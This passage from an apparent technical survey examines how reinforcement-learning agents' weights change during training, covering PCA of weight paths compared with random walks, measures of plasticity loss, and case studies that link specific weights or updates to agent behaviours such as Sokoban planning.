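Adding a pull toward a minimum makes the random walk more like training. If each step removes 0.1% of the distance to the minimum, the walk stops spreading after about 500 steps, at about 22 step lengths from the minimum. The pull is stronger in steep directions, so the weights stop spreading there first and keep wandering in flat ones. After enough steps, PCA mostly shows the flat directions, along which the loss changes least. The leading components of an agent's path could therefore be the directions that matter least for its return.

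### What changes when nothing is subtracted

Temporal SVD does not subtract the mean of the checkpoints. Suppose that mean has length 10 and the checkpoints typically lie at a distance of 1 from it. The mean then contributes 100 to the average squared length and the movement contributes 1, so the first singular direction accounts for about 99% of the sum of squared singular values, regardless of how the weights moved.

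*The Ladder in Chaos* sums the singular values themselves, which gives small directions more weight. For a random walk with 1,000 checkpoints and the same proportions, the first direction would hold about 62% of that sum and the first eight 75%. The researchers found that very few directions held 50% to 80% of the sum, so the concentration they measured does not require learning.

The detour ratios allow a more detailed comparison with a random walk. If the weights start far from zero compared with how far they move, the first direction is close to the mean, and projections onto the next four are cosines with half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half cycles and two cycles. The predicted ratios are therefore 1, 1, infinite, 3 and infinite. The walker-walk ratios follow this pattern, with very large values in place of infinite ones.

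The robots trained with TD3 have different ratios, but the same reasoning can cover them. Let *R* be the length of the starting weights and *L* the typical distance a random walk covers from start to end. With time *s* running from 0 to 1, the position along each direction follows a curve of the form

$$\cos\bigl(\omega(1-s)\bigr), \qquad \text{where } \omega \tan \omega = (L/R)^2$$

Each positive solution for ω gives one direction. The table compares the resulting ratios with measured ones:

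| Path | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Direction 4 | Direction 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, starting far from zero | 1 | 1 | infinite | 3 | infinite |
| Walker-walk agent | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1048 | 3.02 | 164 |
| Random walk, starting at zero | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Random walk, *L* = 7*R* | 1.00 | 2.66 | 5.73 | 5.59 | 11.99 |
| Hopper agent | 1.01 | 2.76 | 5.68 | 5.94 | 12.89 |
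| HalfCheetah agent | 1.00 | 2.86 | 6.26 | 5.61 | 15.09 |

The walk with *L* = 7*R* reproduces the odd drop from direction 3 to direction 4 in the HalfCheetah ratios. All its ratios are within 9% of those for Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, but its fifth ratio is about 20% too low for HalfCheetah. The value 7 was fitted to the measured ratios, so the match is less impressive than a correct prediction made in advance. Someone with the original checkpoints could test this value by measuring how far the TD3 weights moved compared with their starting length.

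*The Ladder in Chaos* does not compare its projections with those of a random walk. Its 2023 version does not cite the random-walk result and suggests looking for the cause of the waves in how the critic learns. The critic may well contribute, but the waves are not good evidence that it does, because they would appear without a critic.

The match does not mean that the agents' learning was random. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses work by Shinn in which PCA produced oscillating components from data that merely changed smoothly over time. An agent that improved steadily while its direction of movement changed gradually could produce much the same waves.

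### When a turning point is real

A real change of direction can look almost identical to the random-walk pattern. Suppose one weight moves from 0 to 1 in the first half of training, and another does the same in the second half. PCA assigns 80% of the variance to the first component and 20% to the second. Position along the first component rises steadily, while position along the second reverses direction at the halfway point. The plot is a V instead of a parabola, but noise could easily hide the difference.

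Researchers who simulate proteins have the same problem and use a score called cosine content to detect random diffusion. *Impact of M36I polymorphism on the interaction of HIV-1 protease* applies it to the first two components of a simulation. With *p*ᵢ(*t*) as the position along component *i* and *T* as the length of the run, the score is

$$c_i = \frac{2}{T}\,\frac{\left(\int_0^T \cos(i\pi t/T)\,p_i(t)\,dt\right)^2}{\int_0^T p_i(t)^2\,dt}$$

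A perfect cosine scores 1, but steady movement in a straight line scores 0.986 on the first component, so a high score can't be used to tell a random path from a directed one. Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. The highest score in *Can molecular dynamics simulations help* was 0.65, and the researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

Independent evidence is useful for interpreting a projection. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to predict numbers generated by a limited set of hidden rules. Some of the networks first learned a general method that also worked for new rules, then specialised in the rules they had been trained on. Carroll and colleagues represented each checkpoint by its predictions for 512 fixed sequences and applied one PCA to 24 runs that differed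 in the number of rules. The paths of the networks that switched methods first bent toward the general method and then turned away.

The turn coincided with the lowest error on new rules, and Carroll and colleagues say they consider it meaningful only for that reason. That error also reached its lowest point at different times depending on the training set, from about step 2,600 with 16 rules to step 39,900 with 724. A turn that always came at the halfway point would be much less convincing.

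A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* warns against dismissing every such curve. If learning happens in stages, the first component may track progress through development, and the second may turn at the midpoint of development even when that is not the midpoint of training. The commenter describes this as a partly proved conjecture that seems to hold in some systems.

### Controls for a projection

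The easiest control is to subtract the mean and repeat the decomposition. If the first direction loses most of its share, it mainly reflected the weights' average position rather than their movement. The comparison paths below need the same centring and checkpoint times as the real path. Carroll and colleagues got noticeably different curves from evenly and logarithmically spaced checkpoints of the same runs.

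The researcher can next compare the real path with a random walk that has the same step sizes. One way to build the walk is to randomly reverse the sign of each recorded movement between checkpoints, which preserves the movement's length and the line it lies along. Drawing random vectors instead, with lengths matched layer by layer, would spread the walk over all directions, whereas real gradients lie mostly in a few steep ones. If momentum makes successive movements similar, the researcher can reverse them in blocks. If the first principal component explains much more of the variance in the real path than in these walks, the real path probably has a consistent drift.

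Shuffling the updates tests whether their order matters. The shuffled path has the same start and end as the real one, so any overall drift remains. In the two-weight example, shuffling mixes the two weights' movements, so the path runs roughly along the diagonal and the V disappears. Shuffling the updates of a random walk leaves its parabola. If step sizes changed a lot during training, shuffling within shorter stretches is better. Both controls need only the dot products between updates, so a researcher can repeat them hundreds of times without training another agent.

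Another commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* proposed a permutation test, which is less suitable. It compares the components with those of data whose correlations have been destroyed. A random walk would also look structured under this test, because each of its points is close to the last. Shuffling whole checkpoints would not help either, because PCA ignores their order and would return the same components.

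Training an agent with random rewards takes more compute but is closer to the real process. On the cheese grid, each episode could receive a return drawn at random from those in a normal run at the same point in training, whatever the mouse did. The average REINFORCE update is then zero, while the network, the optimiser and the noise remain. Random rewards for individual steps would be worse, because longer episodes would contain more of them, so the mouse could learn to avoid the cheese. If a bend also appears in the random-reward run, learning to find cheese isn't needed to explain it.

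Lorch suggested applying a single PCA to several training runs. For ten independent random walks from the same starting weights, nine components would each explain about 9% of the variance, because the walks move in unrelated directions. A first component that explained 40% would therefore point to something the runs share. By the same calculation, the first two components would explain roughly 7% of the variance in 24 independent walks. Carroll and colleagues' first two explained 27.5%, which is a more impressive result than 76% for a single run.

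Their networks all started from the same weights. When networks start from different random weights, the leading components of the weights may only show which run is which, so it is better to compare action probabilities.

### Findings that do not depend on the picture

The steady advance along the first direction, the waves along later ones and the large share of variance in the leading directions are weak evidence about what an agent learned. Schneider and colleagues' finding that gradients lie mostly in steep directions is better supported, because they identified those directions from the curvature of the loss rather than from the path.

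The trimming and boosting experiments also still provide some evidence, because they changed the weights and measured the effect on the return. In a pure random walk, each step is independent of the previous ones, so pushing the weights further along their recent path should not help. The higher scores on Walker2d and Ant therefore suggest that the weights were drifting in a useful direction, although the tuning may account for part of the gain.

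Trimming may help simply by reducing noise in the weights, even if the leading directions have no meaning of their own. If those directions are slow waves, keeping eight of them over a window of 2,000 saved policies removes most movement that reverses more often than about once every 290 policies, which is close to averaging the weights over time. Replacing the trimmed policy with a plain moving average of recent weights would test this explanation.

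## Weight statistics that accompany failing learning

The size of the weights, the share of hidden units that no longer respond, and the rank of the learned features can each be tracked as one number per checkpoint, without projection. Researchers watch these statistics for signs that an agent is losing plasticity, its ability to learn new things. Reinforcement-learning agents are at particular risk because their training targets keep changing, so they repeatedly have to overwrite old predictions.

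There is a direct way to measure plasticity, but it is expensive. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, paused their DQN agents every 5,000 steps and trained copies of the network for 2,000 steps on arbitrary new targets. They define plasticity as

$$\mathcal{P}(w_t) = b - \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(w_t^{*})\right]$$

where *b* is a fixed baseline error and the second term is the copies' average error after the extra training. If *b* is 1 and the error is 0.1 for copies of the starting network but 0.6 for later ones, plasticity has fallen from 0.9 to 0.4. With ten sets of targets, each pause costs 20,000 extra updates, which makes cheaper statistics attractive.

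### Weight growth

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant *c* leaves the output unchanged, as *SingularClip* (2026) notes. It follows that the gradient shrinks as the weights grow:

$$f(x; cw) = f(x; w) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla L(cw) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(w)$$

If the weights double, the gradient halves, and a step of a given length turns the longer weight vector only half as far. Each step of plain gradient descent therefore turns the vector a quarter as far as before. Adam compensates for the smaller gradient, so its steps turn the vector half as far as before.

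In networks without normalisation, large weights can saturate the units. A tanh unit's output lies between −1 and 1. When the output is 0.95, the slope is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so the unit passes back less than a tenth of the gradient it receives.

Elsayed, Lan and colleagues (2024) linked weight growth to falling returns in *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents with two hidden layers of 64 tanh units for 30 million steps, with 30 runs per task. On four simulated robot tasks, the agents improved and then gradually got worse, while their weights grew and more of their units saturated.

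The remedy was to clip each weight after every update. If a layer's initial weights lie between −*s* and *s*, clipping keeps its weights between −κ*s* and κ*s* throughout training. For a unit with 64 inputs, *s* is 1/√64, or 0.125, so κ = 3 sets the limit at 0.375. The clipped agents kept improving. Clipping also greatly helped DQN and a related algorithm on eight Atari games, with ten times the usual number of updates per environment step.

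Elsayed and colleagues provide good evidence that weight clipping helps, but they don't isolate weight size as the cause. They prove that clipping also limits how far one update can change the network's output, and the clipped PPO policies did change less per update. These smaller changes alone might have prevented the decline. Elsayed and colleagues also left out the robot tasks on which ordinary PPO did not decline.

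Weight size is an unreliable warning sign of plasticity loss. Lyle and colleagues found that, across 128 DQN agents, larger weights were associated with greater plasticity loss when the observations came from CIFAR-10, but with slightly less when they were handwritten digits. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) reports steady weight growth in a deep linear network that kept its plasticity.

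A falling weight norm can also mean that some units have stopped responding. According to *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026), these units receive no gradient, so weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, shrinks their weights unopposed.

### Dormant units

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the usual definition of such units. They divide a unit's average absolute output by the average for its layer:

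$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k(x)|}$$

Here *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of unit *i* in situation *x*, and *H* is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. Suppose four units have average outputs of 2.5, 1.2, 0.25 and 0.05. The layer average is 1, so only the last unit is dormant at τ = 0.1, and none is at τ = 0.025. Sokar and colleagues used a threshold of 0 to study dormancy and usually 0.1 to reduce it.

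Most of these networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative in every situation, its gradient is also zero and its incoming weights stop changing. Unchanging weights alone don't prove that a unit is dormant, since 10% to 40% of the parameters after the first layer barely changed in the healthy runs of *The Ladder in Chaos*.

Moving targets seem to be the main reason units go dormant. Sokar and colleagues found that the number of dormant units in an image classifier fell during training when the labels stayed fixed, but jumped each time the labels were reshuffled. Dormancy also rose in agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded experience, but fell once the targets were fixed as well.

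Adam can make a sudden change of target more damaging. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, and the second average normally adapts more slowly. If the gradient has been near zero for a long time and then jumps to a constant value, the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999 produce steps that peak at about 6.6 times their normal size. Lyle and colleagues found that this kind of instability shut down most of a small network's ReLU units, and that a less extreme setting of the optimiser prevented it.

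To test whether dormancy hurts performance, Sokar and colleagues periodically gave dormant units new random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero. They applied this method, called ReDo, to DQN agents on 17 Atari games. Raising the number of updates per environment step from 0.25 to as much as 2 produced more dormant units and made scores collapse in agents trained without ReDo, while agents trained with it avoided the collapse and benefited from the extra updates.

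Resetting random units or the most active ones made performance collapse. These controls are weak evidence that dormancy is harmful, because they also destroy units the agent is using and would have hurt performance even if dormancy were harmless. The better evidence is that agents performed better with ReDo than with no resetting.

Lost capacity may be only part of the problem. Permanently removing dormant units did not lower the score, and making networks up to four times as wide improved it only slightly. A recycled unit may help because it can still learn, unlike an extra unit that soon goes dormant.

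The definition also misses some failures. In a follow-up, *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe "zombie" units, which are ReLU units whose input is always positive. These units pass on gradients and look fully active, but they compute only a linear function, so a network full of them can represent much less. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) recommends checking how much gradient reaches each unit instead of how active it is. In *Stagnant Neuron* (2026), existing reset methods for teams of agents worked better when they chose units by a different criterion, called stagnation.

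Resetting doesn't remove dormancy completely either. ReDo greatly reduced the number of dormant units, but Sokar and colleagues note that some remained.

### Feature rank

The outputs of the last hidden layer are the features from which an agent computes its action scores or predicted returns. Researchers put them in a matrix with one row per situation and one column per unit. The effective rank is the smallest *k* for which the *k* largest singular values make up 99% of the total:

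$$\text{effective rank} = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{j}\sigma_j} \geq 0.99\right\}$$

Singular values of 60, 30, 9.5 and 0.5 give an effective rank of 3. Low rank restricts what the output layer can learn without new features. At rank 1, every situation has the same features apart from scale, so raising one prediction moves all the others in proportion.

Kumar and colleagues found in 2020 that falling rank accompanied falling scores on many Atari games. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, tested the link on agents that learn from recorded experience. Rank and return rose together across a narrow range of training settings, but across a broad range the relationship disappeared and almost reversed.

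The relationship between rank and performance depended strongly on the type of unit. On the game Gravitar, ReLU agents with above-median rank scored 1.15 higher on a normalised scale than those below the median, but the gap for tanh agents was only 0.19. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the rank by 67 on average but did not reliably improve performance.

Low rank can also occur both early in learning and after learning has failed. In the ReLU agents, rank often dropped to a single digit within the first few updates, while the agents learned simple behaviour. It rose as returns improved, and in some runs it collapsed again along with the return. After a fixed number of updates, agents with a very low learning rate had low rank because they had barely started learning, while those with a very high rate had low rank because their learning had already failed.

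Todorov and Sabatelli's agents performed normally with very few features, which is another reason not to treat low dimension as failure. On Humanoid, PPO learned reliably through a fixed eight-dimensional bottleneck with perpendicular directions of equal length. When they replaced it with a random bottleneck of the same dimension, the features grew rapidly and performance fell.

### Policy churn

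Policy churn is the share of situations in which one update changes the agent's preferred action. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured it on 15 Atari games and found that it averaged about 9% for a version of DQN and 6% for a larger agent. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change 10% of the preferred actions. The median guess was 1,000, but for DQN it took roughly one.

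At a rate of 10%, each update would change the preferred move of a mouse trained with DQN in about 1,450 of the 14,520 situations on the cheese grid. A researcher comparing two distant checkpoints should therefore also compare neighbouring ones to see how much of the difference is routine.

On Pong, churn continued after the score had stopped changing and learning had apparently finished, with each update still changing about 5% of preferred actions. Holding the data fixed or replacing the moving targets with observed returns made little difference, but replacing the deep network with a linear one greatly reduced churn. Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn comes from noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every situation.

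Some churn is useful because the changing preferences help agents try new things. Schaul and colleagues removed churn from the agent's behaviour by choosing actions with an old copy of the network, refreshed every 120,000 frames, or about 7,500 updates. They separately removed the random actions that DQN uses to explore. Many agents coped with one of these changes, but performance collapsed in most games when both were made.

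In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that churn worsens as an agent loses plasticity. They trace this to falling rank in the matrix of dot products between the network's gradients for different inputs. As the rank falls, the gradients become less distinct, so learning about one situation increasingly disturbs the predictions for others. A training penalty that reduced churn helped prevent the fall in rank and improved learning on several sets of changing tasks.

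### Causes or symptoms

The argument that these statistics cause learning to fail rests on interventions. In *Forager* (2026), a small test environment for agents that have to keep learning, pulling the weights toward their initial values completely prevented PPO's loss of plasticity, and pulling them toward zero largely prevented it. DQN did not lose plasticity severely even without these interventions.

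Such results are hard to interpret because each remedy changes several things at once. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls its plasticity measures "correlative indicators", and *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) argues that methods such as ReDo do not establish why plasticity is lost.

In 2023, Lyle and colleagues made the strongest case against a single cause of plasticity loss. They reasoned that a true cause should have a consistent relationship with plasticity, and looked at weight size, weight rank, feature rank and inactive units in their 128 agents. Each measure was positively correlated with plasticity in one learning problem and negatively in another, and most of the correlations were weak.

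In 2024, Lyle and colleagues qualified that reasoning. Growing weights can saturate a network, so that little gradient gets through and the weights stop growing. A badly damaged network can therefore have smaller weights than a healthy one, even though weight growth caused the damage. They now describe several independent mechanisms by which learning fails, so blocking one leaves the others. In image classification, normalisation combined with weight decay worked best. In Atari agents, normalisation gave modest gains, but weight decay interfered with learning.

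Other work examines the shape of the loss function. Lyle and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary training with a random walk that had the same starting weights and step sizes. Curvature grew in both, but its largest values grew much faster in training, and only training made the gradients for different inputs conflict, so the size of the weight changes alone does not explain these differences. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) instead attributes loss of plasticity to the disappearance of directions with appreciable curvature.

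The learning problem may also matter more than any of these statistics. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports much less trouble with learning when tasks change gradually. Lyle and colleagues had found the same in 2024 when they randomised an image classifier's labels 1% at a time instead of all at once. They also showed that training on targets with a large average is enough to damage later learning, even if the targets never change. This could affect any agent that predicts large returns. With a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, the predicted return approaches 100.

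Most plausibly, weight growth and dormancy can each cause damage in some networks, while feature rank is more often a by-product. None of the three reliably measures plasticity across tasks and networks.

### The same statistics for opposite strategies

Even a perfect measure of plasticity would reveal little about what an agent has learned. In a network that guides the mouse to the cheese, swapping the output weights and biases for "up" and "down" doesn't change the weight norm. The hidden units also respond exactly as before, so the number of dormant units and the feature rank stay the same. Making the same swap at every checkpoint would leave the measured churn unchanged too. But the mouse would move down whenever it would otherwise have moved up.

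The statistics are still useful for deciding whether to investigate a plateau further. If the return is flat, most units are dormant, and copies of the network learn new targets slowly, the agent may have lost the ability to improve. If the copies learn quickly, the plateau is more likely due to a settled strategy, rare rewards, or interference between skills, and distinguishing these requires examining the agent's behavior.

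## Case studies linking updates to behaviours

One way to connect an agent's weights with its behaviour is to pick a single habit and look for the weights or updates behind it. Researchers have tried this on agents in mazes, a block-building game and a box-pushing puzzle, and on a few networks that are not agents. Changing those weights should change the habit, and ideally little else, since it isn't enough for the habit and a pattern in the weights to appear at the same time.

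### The maze-solving mouse

Ulisse Mini's arrow plots follow a maze-solving mouse through training. Each arrow combines the probabilities of the four moves in one cell:

$$\text{arrow} = (p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{left}},\; p_{\text{up}} - p_{\text{down}})$$

If the network gives 50% to right, 10% to left, 30% to up and 10% to down, the arrow points 0.4 to the right and 0.2 up. The arrow loses some information, because a mouse that goes left half the time and right half the time gets no arrow, just like one that stands still.

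The network learned to avoid a wall at the bottom right and one at the middle left at different times. If the two walls look alike from close up, this rules out a network that sees only the mouse's immediate surroundings. Mini already knew that the network receives a picture of the whole maze, so this was more a demonstration of the method than a discovery. The agent never trained on the maze in the plots, so the order in which it learned to avoid the walls shows how its general skill carried over to a new maze.

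In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Mini and colleagues studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves a mouse through mazes containing cheese. During training, the cheese was always within a 5 by 5 area in the top right corner, so going to the corner and going to the cheese both earned rewards. The trained network does some of each. The researchers replaced the activity of several channels halfway through the network with activity from a different maze. The mouse behaved much as before if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and quite differently if it was not. These channels evidently encode the cheese's position.

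Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed the cheese from one maze and found that the mouse still moved up, toward the corner, with a probability of over 80%. They wondered whether the network treated the corner as a step toward the cheese. But when they put the mouse in the corner and the cheese at the bottom left, the probability of moving toward the cheese was under 10%. Each test used a single maze. Both tests examined the finished network, so they don't show which updates produced these behaviours.

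### Baker's decomposition of gradients

In *Performing an SVD on a time-series matrix of gradient updates*, Garrett Baker proposed a way to find those updates after trying it on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Baker saved the gradient at each of about 2,000 updates as a column of a matrix. An SVD of the whole matrix crashed the computer, so Baker used random samples of 400 columns. On average, 92.5 singular values were larger than a tenth of the largest one. This looked very small to Baker, who had expected around 2,000 if nothing interesting was going on.

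The comparison is too generous, since a matrix with 400 columns has at most 400 non-zero singular values. Baker did check that the sampled gradients came close to spanning some of the others. A commenter raised the more serious problem that gradients shrink during training. Suppose 1,000 updates are all perpendicular to each other, and update *n* has length 1/*n*. The singular values are then 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Only ten of them are at least a tenth of the largest, even though no two updates share a direction. Baker agreed that leaving out the early updates would be a useful check, and that a random matrix was probably a better comparison.

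The next step was the maze test, in which Baker expected the mouse to learn "go to the top right" early and "go to the cheese" late. An SVD of the gradients finds directions in weight space and shows how strong each one is at different times during training, so the corner habit should have a direction that is strong early, and the cheese habit one that is strong late. Removing the cheese direction from the weights should then make the mouse run to the corner and ignore the cheese.

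This could fail even if Baker was right about the order of learning. Suppose the early updates all point along *a*, the late ones all point along *b*, both groups are equally large, and the two directions are 60 degrees apart. The SVD has to return perpendicular directions, so it returns *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Each is as strong in the early updates as in the late ones, so neither corresponds to one habit.

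Baker asked for collaborators to run the maze test, but neither the post nor the discussion below it reports a result.

A reply to the post gives another reason for doubt, describing a similar SVD of 400 checkpoints from a network whose algorithm Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had already worked out. Only five singular values passed Baker's threshold. The first component seemed to contain memorised answers, and subtracting it from the network improved performance on new problems. The other four were hard to interpret, even though researchers could read the trigonometric identities the network used directly from its weights. The commenter, who had worked with the same setup, considered SVD and PCA poor tools for finding interpretable components.

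### Tracing updates to training examples

Researchers can also trace updates to the training examples that caused them, rather than decomposing the updates. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* does this for small language models with 12.2 million parameters. It records how far each example moved every weight outside the word-embedding layers, which took 882 GB. Earlier records of each batch's combined effect had been too noisy to show any pattern.

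At each update, the researchers kept only the largest shifts, in about 0.13% of the weights, and looked for words that were unusually common in the examples that caused them. The weights of one neuron often shifted sharply when an example contained the word "war". Setting this neuron's weights to zero flipped the prediction in 56% of the cases where the model predicted "war" either before or after the change. The neuron had not stood out in its activity on the word "war".

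Zeroing the neuron tests the weights directly, but the result only weakly links the neuron to "war". Predictions of "brigade" flipped just as often, though the tracing had not flagged that word. In the examples the post prints, the model predicted "war" only after the neuron was zeroed, so the neuron had been suppressing the word in those sentences. Zeroing a neuron also removes the effect of every update that shaped it, not just those traced to "war". The method flagged 46 neurons and found a recognisable link to particular words for 23 of them, none in the first two layers. It did not work for attention heads, the parts of a language model that relate words to each other.

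Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, brought the approach to agents trained with PPO. Their unit is a single training record, which contains a situation, the action the agent took and its estimated advantage. To find out how record *i* affected the probability of action *a* in situation *s*, they calculate

$$I_i = \sum_j \nabla_w \log \pi_{w_j}(a \mid s) \cdot \nabla_w L_i(w_j)$$

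where *L*ᵢ is the PPO objective for that record, and the sum covers the updates that used the record in one round of training. The score is positive if raising the objective for the record also makes the action more likely.

In a driving simulation, Hu and colleagues followed how an agent learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, almost regardless of the situation. Later, the most influential records came from situations like the target one, with a car just ahead. By the end, most scores were close to zero and dominated by noise. The shift towards similar situations suggests that the network had begun to treat them as a group, a more specific finding than any plot of the weights' path has produced. When Hu and colleagues removed the records with the most harmful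 scores during training, the agents learned better. This supports using the scores to identify records that affect return, but it does not support the account of how the agent learned to slow down.

These scores cover only one round, and later updates can undo a record's effect. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracks that effect through the rest of training. For a single weight, each later gradient step multiplies the effect by 1 − *αh*, where *α* is the learning rate and *h* is the curvature. If *αh* is 0.01, less than 1% of the effect remains after 500 updates, while in a flat direction, where *h* is 0, all of it remains. A large change in the weights can therefore have almost no effect on the final policy. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, Liu and colleagues found records that looked harmful within their own round but helped in the long run.

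They tested their scores by retraining agents without some of the data and measuring what changed. The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual effects:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Scores that ignore later updates | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Scores that follow later updates | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The new method is clearly better, but even its predictions are only weakly related to what happens when the data is removed. The test also covered just two consecutive rounds. Liu and colleagues tried including each record's effect on the data the agent collects later. This made almost no difference, though two rounds leave little time for such an effect to build up. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) states that no known evaluation of these methods in reinforcement learning reports how much results vary between random seeds.

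### Reading a strategy from the finished weights

EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried to work out an agent's strategy without any record of its training. The agent had learned with PPO to chop wood in Minetest, an open-source game similar to Minecraft. The researchers had made the task easier by having the agent dig constantly and giving it extra rewards, such as one for having a tree in view.

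The researchers started from the weights alone and used gradients to construct images that would make the network turn left or right. The images were hard to interpret, but they suggested that the agent turns toward rough textures, such as trees. The researchers called this "very flimsy evidence" and tested the idea with screenshots from the game. Mirroring a screenshot reversed the direction in which the agent preferred to turn. The agent also turned toward trees at night, when they are brighter than their surroundings, so it cannot simply be steering toward dark areas.

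The researchers found one neuron in the second layer and another in the third that responded fairly consistently to trees. The gradient showed that more activity in the third-layer neuron would shift the agent's turn in the expected direction. But a gradient only describes the effect of a very small change, and the researchers don't report switching the neuron off. They could not interpret a large group of other second-layer features, and concluded that they did not fully understand the network. They mainly got a hypothesis from the weights, and the best evidence for it came from watching how the agent responded to altered images.

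Guessing a network's algorithm from what would solve the task is also risky. One researcher wrote the weights of a gridworld network by hand and got an optimal policy, but gradient descent later found a very different algorithm. The handwritten network only had to rank the best action first, so its values for different actions were often nearly equal. Larger gaps between the values lowered the training loss, although they did not change the optimal policy.

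### Following a planner through training

Few studies follow a mechanism from one checkpoint to the next. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, researchers who find a mechanism in a language model usually don't know whether it exists at other checkpoints or in copies trained from other random seeds. Some structures in finished networks have turned out to be leftovers from early training.

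*Visualizing and Understanding Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Cohan, 2021) studies an agent that moves along a line toward a goal. The agent's state is just its position and speed, so the whole policy fits on a two-dimensional map. Cohan coloured the map according to which of the network's ReLU units were on. The coloured regions became finer between steps 5 and 50 of training, especially around the goal. This shows where the policy became more detailed, but not what the extra detail was for.

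The most thorough work concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. The agents in these studies use a three-layer network that runs three times before every move. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside one of these agents. They trained probes, simple classifiers applied to the network's internal activity, to predict whether the agent would later push a box off a given square and in which direction.

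Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and trained new probes for each. At the checkpoints where the probes did well, the agent also solved more levels if it had to wait five steps before moving. One would expect this if the agent used the extra time to improve its plan. But many abilities improve early in training, so the correlation alone is modest evidence.

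They also added the probes' directions to the trained agent's internal activity to make it take a longer route than necessary. In the last layer, this worked in 99% of cases for the agent's own route and 81% for the route of a box, compared with 28% and 4% for random directions. These results show that the plans affect behaviour, but the intervention changed only the network's activity, not its weights, so it does not identify which weights produce the plans.

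Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did find some of those weights in a similar agent, as described in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The agent stores its plan in channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. A high number for a square in a "box right" channel means the agent intends to push a box on that square to the right. Small blocks of weights, called kernels, extend the plan square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Other kernels resolve conflicts between directions on the same square by making each direction strengthen itself and weaken the others until one dominates.

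To see when this winner-takes-all mechanism formed, Taufeeque and colleagues calculated a score at each checkpoint:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s - c}{|s| + |c|}$$

Here *s* is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves, and *c* is the average weight between different directions. The score was about −1 early in training and reached +1 after 19 million steps, less than 1% of the 2-billion-step run. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a rapid phase transition.

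The formula exaggerates how sudden the change was. The score is exactly +1 whenever *s* is positive and *c* is negative, whatever their sizes, so weights of 0.001 and −0.001 get the same score as the final values of about 0.5 and −0.2. The jump shows when the signs changed, but the weights kept growing long afterwards. Taufeeque and colleagues also don't compare the timing with any change in how the agent chose its routes.

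Their tests on the finished weights are stronger. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, the network normally settles on one within a couple of steps. After the researchers set the kernels between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active, as the winner-takes-all account predicts. They showed this on only one specially built level.

A second test enabled the agent to solve larger levels. It had trained on 10 by 10 boards and failed on much larger ones because the activity that represents the plan faded with distance. Multiplying the kernels that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve a zigzag level at sizes up to 25 by 25, instead of 15 by 15, and another level at 40 by 40. The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at that setting. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels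 worked less well. The test is good evidence that the strength of the memory weights limits how far the agent can plan, but weaker evidence that the identified kernels alone carry out the planning.

Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks trained from different random seeds. All four had similar channels and similar kernels for extending plans, and most showed the winner-takes-all pattern. The paper leaves some behaviour unexplained, such as how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

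### Which links researchers tested by changing weights

The Sokoban planner is the only ordinarily trained agent here for which researchers changed specific weights and saw the predicted effect. Tests of this kind also succeeded for the "war" neuron and the memorisation component, but in networks that learned from fixed data. For the maze-solving mouse and the Minetest agent, the evidence comes from altered images, altered activity and gradients, while the arrow plots don't involve the weights.

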